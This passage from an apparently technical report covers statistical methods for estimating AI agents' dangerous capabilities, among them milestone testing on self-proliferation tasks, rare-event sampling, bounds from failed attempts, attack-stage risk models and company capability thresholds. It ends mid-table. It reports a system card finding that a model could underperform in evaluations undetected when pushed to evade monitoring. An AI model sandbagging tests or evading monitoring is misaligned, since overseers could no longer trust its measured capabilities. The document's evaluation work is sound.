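Bulut's model also leaves out a kind of dependence that affects the difficulty estimates. Its language-model and harness effects make an agent better or worse at all tasks equally. But if a language model learned about an obscure software library in training, the related tasks will be easy for every agent that uses that model. Treating ten such agents as separate test takers makes those tasks look easier than they are for other agents, and the estimates look more precise than they are. A testlet effect shared by all agents with the same language model could represent this dependence.

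### What step-level records would add

Nguyen and Fithian, Moss and Bulut all analyse only the final results of runs. None fits a testlet or sequential model to steps, so their work doesn't show how well either model would describe a chained task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* follows agents from state to state, but its model uses probabilities of moving between states instead of abilities and step difficulties.

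Final results can't reveal δ, the effect of something that goes wrong in one run and makes all its steps harder. If a misreading spoils three steps of a run, the record contains one failure, the same as if only one step had failed. The correlation Nguyen and Fithian estimate comes from agents succeeding or failing repeatedly at the same task, so it reflects lasting strengths and weaknesses. To estimate δ, testers need the result of each step in each run.

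The small number of agents would limit a step-level model too. Suppose γ is normally distributed across agents with a variance of 1 on a task, and testers could observe it exactly for each of 26 agents. The variance they calculate would still fall between about 0.5 and 1.6 in 95% of samples. Assuming the same variance for many tasks would make the estimate more precise, but would hide any tasks with unusually strong dependence.

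## Estimating rare full success from milestones

Results for single steps can also help when an agent almost never completes a task. If it succeeds once in a thousand runs, testers need about a thousand full runs on average to see one success, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none in a thousand runs. Estimating such a rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 runs. Few testers can complete that many when each run lasts hours, but for a dangerous task even a small chance of success may be unacceptable.

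### The milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed estimating rare success from shorter runs. They used the method on tasks in self-proliferation, which means copying an agent to other machines and acquiring the resources to keep it running. It has four steps:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order.
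2. Build a prepared state for the start of each milestone, in which a human-written solution has already completed everything before it.
3. Run the agent several times from each prepared state and record how often it passes the next milestone.
4. Multiply these rates.

The product of the milestone pass rates equals the full success rate if the agent must pass every milestone in order and each rate equals the probability, in complete runs, of passing that milestone after passing all earlier ones. This follows from the chain rule of probability.

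According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), Phuong and colleagues ran the agent ten times per milestone and assumed beforehand that every success rate was equally likely. Under that assumption, the average estimate after s passes in n runs is (s + 1)/(n + 2) instead of s/n. With so few runs, the difference is large. If an agent passes each of four milestones in two runs out of ten, multiplying the s/n rates gives 0.16%, while multiplying the adjusted rates gives 0.39%. If the agent never passes one of the milestones, the product of the s/n rates is zero, and testers can only put an upper limit on the success rate.

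Google also used these tasks in its *Gemma 2* (2024) report. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 25 of the 45 milestones, including every milestone in two of the ten tasks, but completed no task from start to finish. These results are compatible because an agent that passes each of four milestones 30% of the time completes the whole task in less than 1% of runs.

### Why milestones reduce the noise

Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, so its full success rate is 0.1%. With 100 full runs, testers have a 90% chance of seeing no success. If they see any, their estimate is at least 1%, ten times too high. With 100 runs at each milestone, they see about ten passes at each, and multiplying the three pass rates usually gives an estimate within a factor of two of the true rate.

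For N full runs, the squared standard error, as a share of the squared true rate p, is

(1/p − 1)/N.

For the product of milestone rates p₁, p₂ and so on, with N runs at each, it is

(1 + x₁/N)(1 + x₂/N)… − 1, where x_i = 1/p_i − 1.

Since 1/p is the product of all the terms 1 + x_i, both expressions contain the same products of x's. The first divides them all by N, while the second divides each product of k x's by N^k. The milestone estimate therefore never has the larger variance. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion with an approximate formula in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

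The table shows the effect for a full success rate of 0.1%, with 100 runs at each milestone.

| Number of milestones | Pass rate at each | Standard error, as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the whole task) | 0.1% | 316% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 84% |
| 3 | 10% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 32% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few milestones. Matching the precision of three milestones would take about 3,400 full runs. The saving in work is smaller than the number of runs suggests, because most full runs fail at the first milestone and testers can stop them there. Those 3,400 runs would contain about 3,800 milestone attempts, compared with 300 for the milestone method. The method can waste effort if one milestone is very hard and the agent nearly always passes the rest, because the extra runs at the easy milestones add almost no precision.

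### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo could complete at least occasionally. The tasks had between two and eight milestones and involved programming, logic and arithmetic. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method. They did 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone.

They graded the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct result for every milestone in the set order. Under the other rule, a run succeeded if its final answer was correct.

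| Task | Full runs, set order | Full runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Debugging program | 30% | 40% | 36% | 45% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 25% | 18% | 23% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 67% | 75% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 48% | 32% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 77% | 84% |
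| Fibonacci square | 27% | 29% | 25% | 33% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 56% | 65% |
| Double then double | 96% | 96% | 95% | 97% |

The measured success rate fell outside the interval for only one task, the agent script, when runs had to follow the set order. It fell outside for seven tasks when only the final answer counted, and the estimate was too low each time. Averaged over the ten tasks, the milestone estimate was 44%, while the measured rate was 46% when runs had to follow the order and 58% when only the final answer counted.

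Some of the seven misses could be due to chance, because the success rate measured from 100 full runs is also uncertain. The method missed by less than one percentage point on the Collatz sequence and by two on the marathon task. But chance can't explain the results for the scavenger hunt and the freon task, where the method estimated success rates of 39% and 56% and the agent succeeded in 79% and 91% of runs.

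The method is meant for estimating rare success, but the test contains little evidence about such cases. Only one task had a success rate below 20%, and its strict rate of 1% comes from a single success. If the true rate were 0.3%, the upper end of the interval, 100 runs would include at least one success about a quarter of the time.

### Other routes to the goal

The milestone method counts only successes that pass through the chosen milestones. If an agent also reaches the goal in other ways, the estimate is too low by the share of successes reached in those ways. In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 79 runs with a correct final answer did not meet the strict rule. Some of them may have followed the intended path without properly submitting an intermediate result, but a milestone test would miss those successes too.

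Agents often depart from the plan in harmless ways. In one of the mathematics problems, the milestone required a speed in kilometres per hour and the model worked in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow with task complexity. Someone debugging a large codebase can often fix several faults in any order, so any fixed sequence of milestones excludes valid solutions. The method works better for a task such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent must download the software, create a wallet and generate an address in that order.

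### Prepared states and shared causes

Prepared states usually raise the estimate, because testers' work tends to be cleaner than the agent's. Jin and colleagues' agents repaired far more bugs when all earlier bugs had correct fixes. A prepared state may also leave out the long history of mistakes the agent would otherwise have in its context. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B was more accurate on their running-total task when it could see only its most recent turns.

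Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, measured how much the starting state matters for current agents. They collected 198 states that other agents had left after declaring a task finished, although hidden tests still failed. Five agents then attempted the same tasks from these states and from a clean start, with the same instructions and no warning about the earlier attempt. Starting from the leftover states lowered their success rates by 21 to 54 percentage points on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, and by 21 to 35 points on Terminal-Bench.

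These drops probably overstate the bias in a milestone test, because every inherited state was faulty and came from another agent. A run that has passed a milestone may contain no faults. But milestone checks are rarely complete, and even small flaws did harm. The median inherited state in DeepSWE already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Agents often accepted the earlier work as it was. In most failed runs on DeepSWE, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the same agents passed most of those tests from a clean start.

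A cause that affects several milestones, such as misread instructions, can make the estimate too low. Each fresh start gives the agent another chance to misread the instructions, whereas an agent that reaches a late milestone in a complete run has probably read them correctly.

Testers can avoid both problems by restarting from states that the agent reached itself, because they then measure the conditional step rates directly. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) used such states to compare two versions of an agent for simulated household tasks, one trained on demonstrations and one trained further with reinforcement learning. By the end of a run, the second version had reached a state two actions from success about six times as often as the first. Testing both versions only from the same late states would have missed this difference.

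Højmark and colleagues also restarted from the agent's own successful runs, keeping the transcript and the number of messages left. This probably explains why their estimates agreed so well with the strict rates, but it also means that their test provides little evidence about the bias from human-written states. The exception to this agreement was the agent script, where only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Continuing from those runs gave an estimate of 0.1%, compared with a strict rate of 1%. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%.

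With so few survivors, the interval can be much too narrow. Suppose the agent can finish 60% of the time from a fifth of the states that pass the first milestone, and never from the rest. If 7% of runs pass the first milestone, the full success rate is 0.07 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.8%. But there is a 21% chance (0.8⁷) that the agent can't finish from any of seven surviving states. All 100 runs at the second milestone would then fail, which would look like strong evidence that the agent can hardly ever pass it. More runs from the same seven states wouldn't help, so testers would need more runs of the first milestone.

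### When two biases cancel

In the following invented example, two agents attempt a harder version of the retailer's job. Each sometimes finishes without producing a clean table, by working out the orders from a summary file instead.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the clean table | 20% | 20% |
| Passes the forecast, from its own table | 10% | 20% |
| Passes the forecast, from the testers' table | 20% | 20% |
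| Passes the stock order | 25% | 25% |
| Succeeds by the other route, as a share of all runs | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| True full success rate | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Milestone estimate | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Agent A completes the planned route in 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.5%, of runs, and the other route brings its full success rate to 1%. With the testers' clean table, its success rate on the forecast doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, so the milestone estimate is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25, which is also 1%. The two figures match because leaving out the other route halves the estimate and using the clean table doubles it, so the two biases cancel.

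Checking the milestone estimate on one agent doesn't guarantee that it will work for the next, especially if the next is better at recovering from its own mistakes. Testers who compared the estimate with thousands of full runs of agent A would conclude that the method works. But agent B's full success rate is 50% higher because it is better at working from its own imperfect table, and its milestone estimate is the same as agent A's.

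### Expert best-of-N

When an agent could not pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. Each time the agent had to act, the model generated N possible actions, and the testers sorted them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then chose the first one that would make progress. Choosing the action in position i cost

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits,

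which is 1 bit for the first action, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. The estimated chance of success without help is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all steps, or 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits.

The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over positions, but they don't depend on how likely the agent is to make progress by itself. If all N actions would make progress, the factor should be close to 1, yet the method assigns at most 1/2. Ten such steps reduce the estimate to less than 0.1%, even if the agent would almost certainly complete them alone.

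Højmark and colleagues tried the method with 16 suggestions per step and three runs per task. Its estimates were too low for all ten tasks, even though leaving failed runs out of the average should have raised them. In the "double then double" task, the agent has to submit 1 and then keep doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, the value it gives for eight steps if the expert always accepts the first suggestion (1/2⁸). The estimate for the agent script task, which the agent almost never completed, was twice as high, at 0.8%.

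Rescaling the bits can't fix this. Adding a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises the bit count by at least one and barely changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so no formula can convert bits into the right success rate for both. In the *Gemma 2* report, Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 11,046 bits of help for the ten self-proliferation tasks. Taken literally, the average of about 1,100 bits per task implies a chance of success below one in 10³⁰⁰. The bits may still be useful for comparing models on the same tasks, since the three models in the report ranked in the same order by bits as by milestones passed.

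A better factor is the share of suggested actions that would make progress. When the same researchers used it on the ten tasks, the estimate for "double then double" rose to 98%. The estimate for the freon task was still only 24%, though the agent completed that task in 58% of runs even under the strict rule. The expert also has to judge every suggestion instead of stopping at the first good one, and may reject an action from which the agent would have recovered.

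### Methods from rare-event sampling

Engineers have long estimated the chance of rare failures by breaking them into more common events. One such method, subset simulation, needs a score for how close each sample comes to the event. Testers draw a set of samples, keep the best 10%, change these slightly at random to produce a new set that scores at least as well, and repeat. If they do this three times and 40% of the last set reaches the event, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. For a probability of one in 100,000, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that the method needs about 100,000 samples, compared with ten million for direct sampling.

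*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often artificially generated prompts make a model produce extremely long responses. This took as few as 200 evaluations. The method is harder to apply to agents, because the number of milestones passed is a coarse score and a small change early in a run can alter everything after it.

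Splitting avoids these small changes. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a simulator saves its complete state whenever a run reaches a new level, and the next set of runs continues from randomly chosen saved states. Højmark and colleagues' version of the milestone method works the same way, so it also misses successes that bypass a level.

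Weighted ensemble sampling, which they recommended for future work, can count those successes. Suppose 100 runs of the retailer's job start with a weight of 0.01 each. At the first checkpoint, five have a clean table and 95 do not. The testers start 50 continuations from each group, each from a run drawn at random, and divide the group's weight equally among them. The continuations with a table have a weight of 0.001 each (0.05/50), and those without one have 0.019 each (0.95/50). If ten of the first group and one of the second succeed, the estimate is 10 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.019, or 2.9%. The milestone method would have given 1%, because it would have dropped the 95 runs without a table.

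Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to text generation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* and showed that the estimate is correct on average however testers group the partial outputs. Poor groups only make it noisier, but the noise can be severe, since a single success in the second group contributed almost two thirds of the estimate above. If the other route is very rare, most tests will miss it and produce estimates that are too low, while a few will produce estimates that are far too high.

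Liu and colleagues tested the method on written responses, where copying a partial output is easy. With agents, testers would also have to copy the files, running programs and transcript. Li and colleagues rebuilt machine states for Terminal-Bench by replaying the recorded commands and saving the result, including live processes. Testers can't do this if the agent has changed something outside their control, such as an account on a public website.

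Importance sampling is a correct way to do what the expert method is meant to do. Testers sample from a modified model that produces the rare event more often, then count each success as p/q, where p is the probability of that output under the original model and q is its probability under the modified one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) modifies the model by altering its internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights instead, and estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion for two small models.

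Importance sampling is difficult with long outputs because the ratio p/q is the product of the probability ratios for every token. If the two models' probabilities differ by just 1% per token, always in the same direction, p/q reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, and an agent's run may contain millions. A few outputs can then dominate the estimate. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack.

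Another approach uses results from other tasks instead of milestones. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta-binomial model to a few attempts at each of many problems and predicts how many problems the language model would solve with far more attempts. This can work well for a whole benchmark, but for a single dangerous task that the agent has never completed, the prediction would depend almost entirely on how similar that task is to the others.

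The choice of method also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found, in tests on small language models, that a method with less bias often did best when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. For a claim that an agent is not capable enough to be dangerous, an underestimate is usually the worse error. Milestones produce underestimates when the agent can reach the goal by a route that the milestones don't cover.

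## What failed attempts can prove about a danger threshold

A few failed attempts with no successes are weak evidence that an agent can't do a dangerous task, or even a single ordinary one. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the standard agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent later made eight more runs on each of those 83 tasks and solved seven of the tasks at least once. The modifications may have had nothing to do with these successes, because an agent that solves a task in one run out of ten on average has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing eight times in a row.

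Testers may have seen an agent fail every attempt at each milestone of a task, with each attempt started from a prepared state. But an agent can keep trying, whether someone is misusing it or it is acting on its own. Testers therefore need to know how likely the agent is to complete the whole task at least once in many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that this probability depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

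### What a failure erases

In their model, the agent must pass k milestones in order. Each attempt is at one milestone and succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier results. The agent can make B attempts in total.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start (full reset), it must pass all k milestones in a row. A row of k successes has probability p^k and can begin at nearly any of the B attempts, so the chance of completing the task is about

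Bp^k.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed (full retention), it needs only k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance is about

(Bp)^k/k!.

For p = 0.01, four milestones and 20 attempts, the formulas give a chance of 1 in 5 million with full reset and 1 in 15,000 with full retention, a difference of a factor of about 333. Both formulas are approximations for large budgets and overstate the chance when the budget is only 20 attempts. The exact values are about 1 in 5.9 million and 1 in 23,000, a factor of about 250.

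A larger budget of attempts widens the gap between full reset and full retention. With 400 attempts, the chance of finishing the task is still about 1 in 250,000 with full reset, but 57% with full retention. An agent that succeeds at a step 1% of the time averages four successes in 400 attempts, which is enough to finish the task if it keeps its progress.

Many tasks fall between the two extremes. If the retailer's agent fails at the forecast, the clean table is still on disk, but the agent may have to redo everything it did after saving that table. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues represent this with checkpoints. A failure erases only the progress made since the last checkpoint, so the agent has to complete every step from one checkpoint to the next without failing.

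### A clean sheet from 2024

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this model to results from the Google DeepMind study that introduced the milestone method. On one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The DeepMind study put the chance of success in one complete run below 1 in 2,700 and made no claim about repeated attempts.

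If an agent passes each milestone with probability p, it fails all 40 tests with probability (1 − p)^40. This is 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so at 97.5% confidence, 40 failures can't rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. An agent with that rate would pass all four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 tries. The published figure of 1 in 2,700 is higher because the original study started by assuming that all success rates are equally likely.

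The next question is how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

| What a failure erases | Attempts covered by the record |
|---|---|
| All progress | 185 |
| Progress since a checkpoint after the second milestone | At least 20 |
| Nothing except the attempt | 10 |

The paper reports the figures for full reset and full retention, and the figure for a checkpoint follows from its general formula. All three count attempts at single milestones. The limit is 166 when counted in whole runs from the start. This is close to the 185 attempts because an agent with a success rate of 8.8% usually fails at the first milestone and so uses only one attempt per run.

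The limit that the 40 failures support depends heavily on the choice of row. If each failure erases all progress, they support a limit of 1% on the chance of completing the task within 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress and passes each milestone 8.8% of the time, 185 attempts give it about 16 successes on average when it needs four. It would then complete the task more than 99.99% of the time, so the same 40 failures support no useful limit.

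More testing also helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. With 20 failures at each milestone instead of ten, the number of attempts covered rises from at least 169 to at least 2,427 with full reset, but only from 10 to 19 with full retention. (A simple formula gives the figure of 169, which an exhaustive computer search raised to 185.) Doubling the tests roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone. With full reset, this cuts the chance of four successes in a row by a factor of about 14. With full retention, the agent needs only about twice as many attempts to make up the difference.

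### How many failures a claim needs

Testers can also choose the claim first and work out how many failed tests they need to support it. Suppose they want to show, at 97.5% confidence, that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task even once in a million attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this requires about 1,200 failed tests with full reset and about 16 million with full retention, or 16 tests for every attempt the claim covers.

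With full reset, the required number of failures grows with the fourth root of the attempt budget, so covering 16 times as many attempts takes twice as many failures. With a checkpoint halfway, it grows with the square root of the budget. With full retention, it grows in proportion to the budget, so testing milestones alone is an impractical way to support a claim about an agent that can try a million times.

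When budgets are large and risks are small, testers should generally divide their tests equally among the milestones. The exception is a stretch between checkpoints so short that the agent would almost certainly get through it within the budget. Suppose a task has three milestones in a row, then a checkpoint, then one last milestone, and the agent passes each milestone 1% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, the agent has only about a 1% chance of passing the first three, but once it reaches the checkpoint, it needs only about 100 attempts on average to pass the last. The last milestone barely lowers the agent's chance of finishing the task, so testing it adds almost nothing to the claim.

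### From prepared states to real use

These limits require that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use never exceeds its chance in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests don't check it. It must hold after any history of successes and failures, not just on average. An agent that learns from its failed attempts violates it, because its fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than any attempt from a fresh start. An agent may also do better in a state it reached by itself than in one that testers built, because it has a record of what it has already tried.

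The model also excludes skipped milestones and other routes to the goal, such as the unintended routes agents found in AISI's harder cyber range.

A simple counterexample shows why the assumption must hold after every history. Suppose a task has two milestones, the agent keeps its progress, and it can make two attempts. A hidden condition holds with probability r each time someone sets the agent to work on the task. If it holds, every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. A test of either milestone from a fresh start then succeeds with probability r, so the model predicts that the agent completes both with probability

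r².

But the true chance is r, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. If r is 5%, the model predicts r², or 0.25%, which is 20 times too low. With four milestones, it would predict r⁴, although the true chance would still be r.

The condition might be whether the agent takes its instructions as permission to go ahead, or whether it happens to notice a helpful file at the start. The misread instructions in earlier examples were a weaker form of this kind of condition.

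If the hidden condition varied independently from test to test, the 40 failures from 2024 would be consistent with an r as high as 8.8%. The agent could then have an 8.8% chance of completing the task in its first four attempts, so the record couldn't support a 1% limit for any budget large enough to finish the task. Testing the milestones separately would have been no more informative than 40 complete runs. Bishop and Povyakalo, whose work on software reliability Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite, derived a bound that allows for any dependence between components. For 40 failures it gives 9.2%, close to the 8.8% found here.

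The evidence is even weaker if the condition was the same in every test, like the missing software that made agents fail every spreadsheet task in the Princeton study. If one such fault could have caused all 40 failures, they would count as a single observation, and r could be as high as 97.5%.

A model that deliberately does badly would also fail every milestone, and all those failures would have the same cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model does so without such pressure, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. But because the model has this ability, more failures alone can't rule out deliberate failure.

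### Risk models that multiply probabilities over attack stages

If an agent fails every attempt, the result can only give an upper limit on how likely it is to succeed. Risk models try to estimate how much harm to expect, and many of them multiply probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the research organisation SaferAI that estimates the yearly harm from a type of attack by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance that an attack succeeds by a given route is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

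Data on these probabilities are scarce, so experts estimate them. The researchers pick a benchmark task and ask the experts how likely attackers would be to complete a step if that were the hardest task the attackers' AI model could reliably solve. The experts also assume that earlier steps succeeded, as the chain rule requires.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine types of cyberattack. They ask experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded, and argue that this is enough because every step is necessary for the whole attack. It is enough if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, but if steps can succeed separately, the assumption leaves out relevant information about the earlier steps.

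Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 18%.

| Estimates that the model multiplies | Resulting chance of passing all five steps |
|---|---|
| The average rate for each step | 0.02% |
| Each step's rate after a success on the previous step | 1.1% |
| Each step's rate after successes on all earlier steps | 5.9% |

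Only the last figure is correct. An attacker who has passed one step has a 50% chance of being skilled, but one who has passed three is almost certainly skilled. Experts who imagine an attack that has gone well so far will probably allow for this, even if the question mentions only the previous step. Each scenario also specifies the type of attacker, which removes some of the variation in skill. The estimates depend on a benchmark score, which partly accounts for the AI model's ability as a shared cause.

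The methodology lets modellers account for other shared causes by adding a common factor that affects several steps. It also mentions copulas, mathematical functions that link probabilities without specifying a cause. Murray and colleagues left these more advanced methods out of their cyber example to keep it simple.

Dependence has the opposite effect when attackers can choose between routes. If two routes each succeed 30% of the time, the model's formula for independent routes gives a 51% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.7²). If a single weakness in the target decides whether both routes work, the chance is only 30%. Ignoring shared causes can therefore make a model underestimate each route and overestimate the benefit of having several. The model also leaves out routes that nobody thought of, which tends to make its estimates too low.

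The methodology paper acknowledges that it omits another link, between the chance of success and the number of attackers. More people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to work. Suppose it is equally likely that 10 groups attack with a 1% chance of success each, or that 90 groups attack with a 9% chance each. The expected number of successful attacks is 4.1, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average chance gives 2.5.

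The model preserves one important kind of dependence. Each round of its simulation uses a single expert's estimates for all the steps, rather than mixing estimates from different experts. If one expert gives each of two steps a 10% chance and another gives each 50%, the average chance of passing both is 13%. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step before multiplying would give 9%.

Murray and colleagues warn that poor testing could bias all their risk models at once. If evaluators don't bring out an AI system's full ability, or if the system deliberately underperforms, the benchmark scores will be too low and so will every estimate that depends on them. The cyber report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Its models are more useful for finding which steps and assumptions matter most.

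Some developers look at costs instead. Google DeepMind (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified the stages where AI could most reduce the usual costs. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes working with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several high-impact attacks and how far AI might lower it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, likewise recommends finding the bottlenecks where AI help would matter most.

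The expected cost of an attack is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, even if the steps depend on one another. The analysis therefore avoids the errors that come from multiplying probabilities, but it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed or how many more people would attempt one if it were cheaper.

### Component tests and company thresholds

Several AI companies have frameworks that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework has two such levels, High and Critical. To assess whether GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI relied on tests of component skills in biology and on a mixture of benchmarks and complete tasks in cybersecurity.

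The Critical level in biology covers help for experts trying to create new threats. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on four related skills, mostly by asking it to predict the results of laboratory experiments. The model scored below the indicative threshold on all four, including 0.528 against 0.600 on one test and a best score of 0.45 against 0.75 on another. OpenAI also tested versions trained not to refuse, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores. OpenAI considers one of the tests easier than an open-ended design problem, so it takes a low score on that test as a sign that Critical capability may be limited.

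This reasoning can be stronger than multiplying milestone rates. If a task requires a certain skill, the chance of completing the task can't exceed the chance of succeeding at the part that needs it. This holds however the parts depend on one another, including through the hidden cause in the counterexample. The four tests don't all have to measure necessary skills, because an agent that truly lacks one necessary skill can't complete the task.

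It is hard to show that any of the skills is necessary. OpenAI describes the tests as proxies, and an expert might reach the same goal without the skill or supply it personally. The tests also measure accuracy rather than rates of success, so someone must judge how low a score must be to rule out meaningful help. OpenAI based three of the four thresholds partly on a survey of 14 experts, and calls them preliminary. A moderately accurate model may also be more useful than its score on a single set of predictions suggests if the person using it can check its predictions and try again.

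Low scores can be hard to interpret. On an older test, which OpenAI has now retired, GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, although its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%. On some tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, Astra got the highest scores the organisation had seen, but on another it did worse than Sol. The four low scores are reasonable evidence that Astra is weak at these predictions, but they don't set an upper limit on the chance that it could help with the complete task, because nobody has measured how the scores relate to that chance.

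The number of tasks also matters. OpenAI's debugging test, which it uses as an early sign of whether a model could speed up AI research, contains 41 real bugs. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to solving 32 of them, which was below the indicative threshold for High capability. But the 95% interval for its success rate on similar bugs runs from about 63% to 88%. On a test of this size, a score just below a threshold would be weak evidence that the model's true success rate is below it.

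In cybersecurity, OpenAI initially put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in the model, and that it had tightened its security controls and paused internal work that did not meet them. This rule suits the evidence that tests can provide. A company that waits for proof of danger may treat a few failed attempts as permission to continue, whereas one that must rule danger out has to ask how many times the model failed and under which conditions.

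By September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach the Critical level. In one test, experts told it to compromise a widely used web browser and gave it no guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. The model adapted its method to the official release in another 12 hours. It also completed a similar test on an operating system.

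Establishing these successes didn't require multiplying success rates across steps or assuming that prepared states resemble real ones. They don't show how often the model would succeed, but OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do. One of the two ways to meet it requires success against many well-protected systems, so two targets alone would be weak evidence. OpenAI also relied on benchmarks and on outside tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in several kinds of software.

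The model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. If the seven challenges were a random sample and the model attempted each once, its true success rate on such challenges could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence. Irregular also ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and up to 64 assistant agents. OpenAI was right not to let these failures outweigh the successes.

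For biology at the High level, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of protection, because it expects that a malicious user would need repeated help with several steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make this difficult. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a ban doesn't erase the answers a user already has, which makes this closer to full retention than to full reset. If a user needs four answers and each request has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of getting all four is 1 in 23,000 with 20 requests and 57% with 400. Bans therefore help mainly by limiting the number of requests, and they lose much of their effect if people can return with new accounts.

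OpenAI's analysis of cyber threats considers whole campaigns, including users who combine harmless-looking steps from different sessions and accounts. One of its tests of resistance to manipulation allows an attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures the effect of repetition directly, without assuming that the attempts are independent, but only for a single unsafe response. A test of the whole chain would have to let the attacker keep each useful answer and continue from there.

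## How to design and report a test of dependent steps

Testers can separate several causes of dependence by starting the same step of a task from different states. The study described here is invented, but the tools to run it exist.

### Three ways to start a step

The study tests one agent on 20 families of office tasks. Each family is a type of job, such as turning sales files into stock orders, and has three variants with different files. Every task has four steps. The agent attempts each variant ten times from the beginning, which makes 600 runs. A run ends at the first failed step, and the harness saves the files and the transcript each time the agent passes a step.

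For every run that reaches step 2, 3 or 4, the testers start two more runs at that step of the same variant. One starts from a clean state that the testers built. The other inherits the files of an earlier run, chosen at random from those that reached the step, but not its transcript. Suppose 360 runs reach step 3, with these results:

| Start of step 3 | Files | Transcript of steps 1 and 2 | Passed | Success rate |
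|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by the agent itself | The agent's own | Yes | 162 of 360 | 0.45 |
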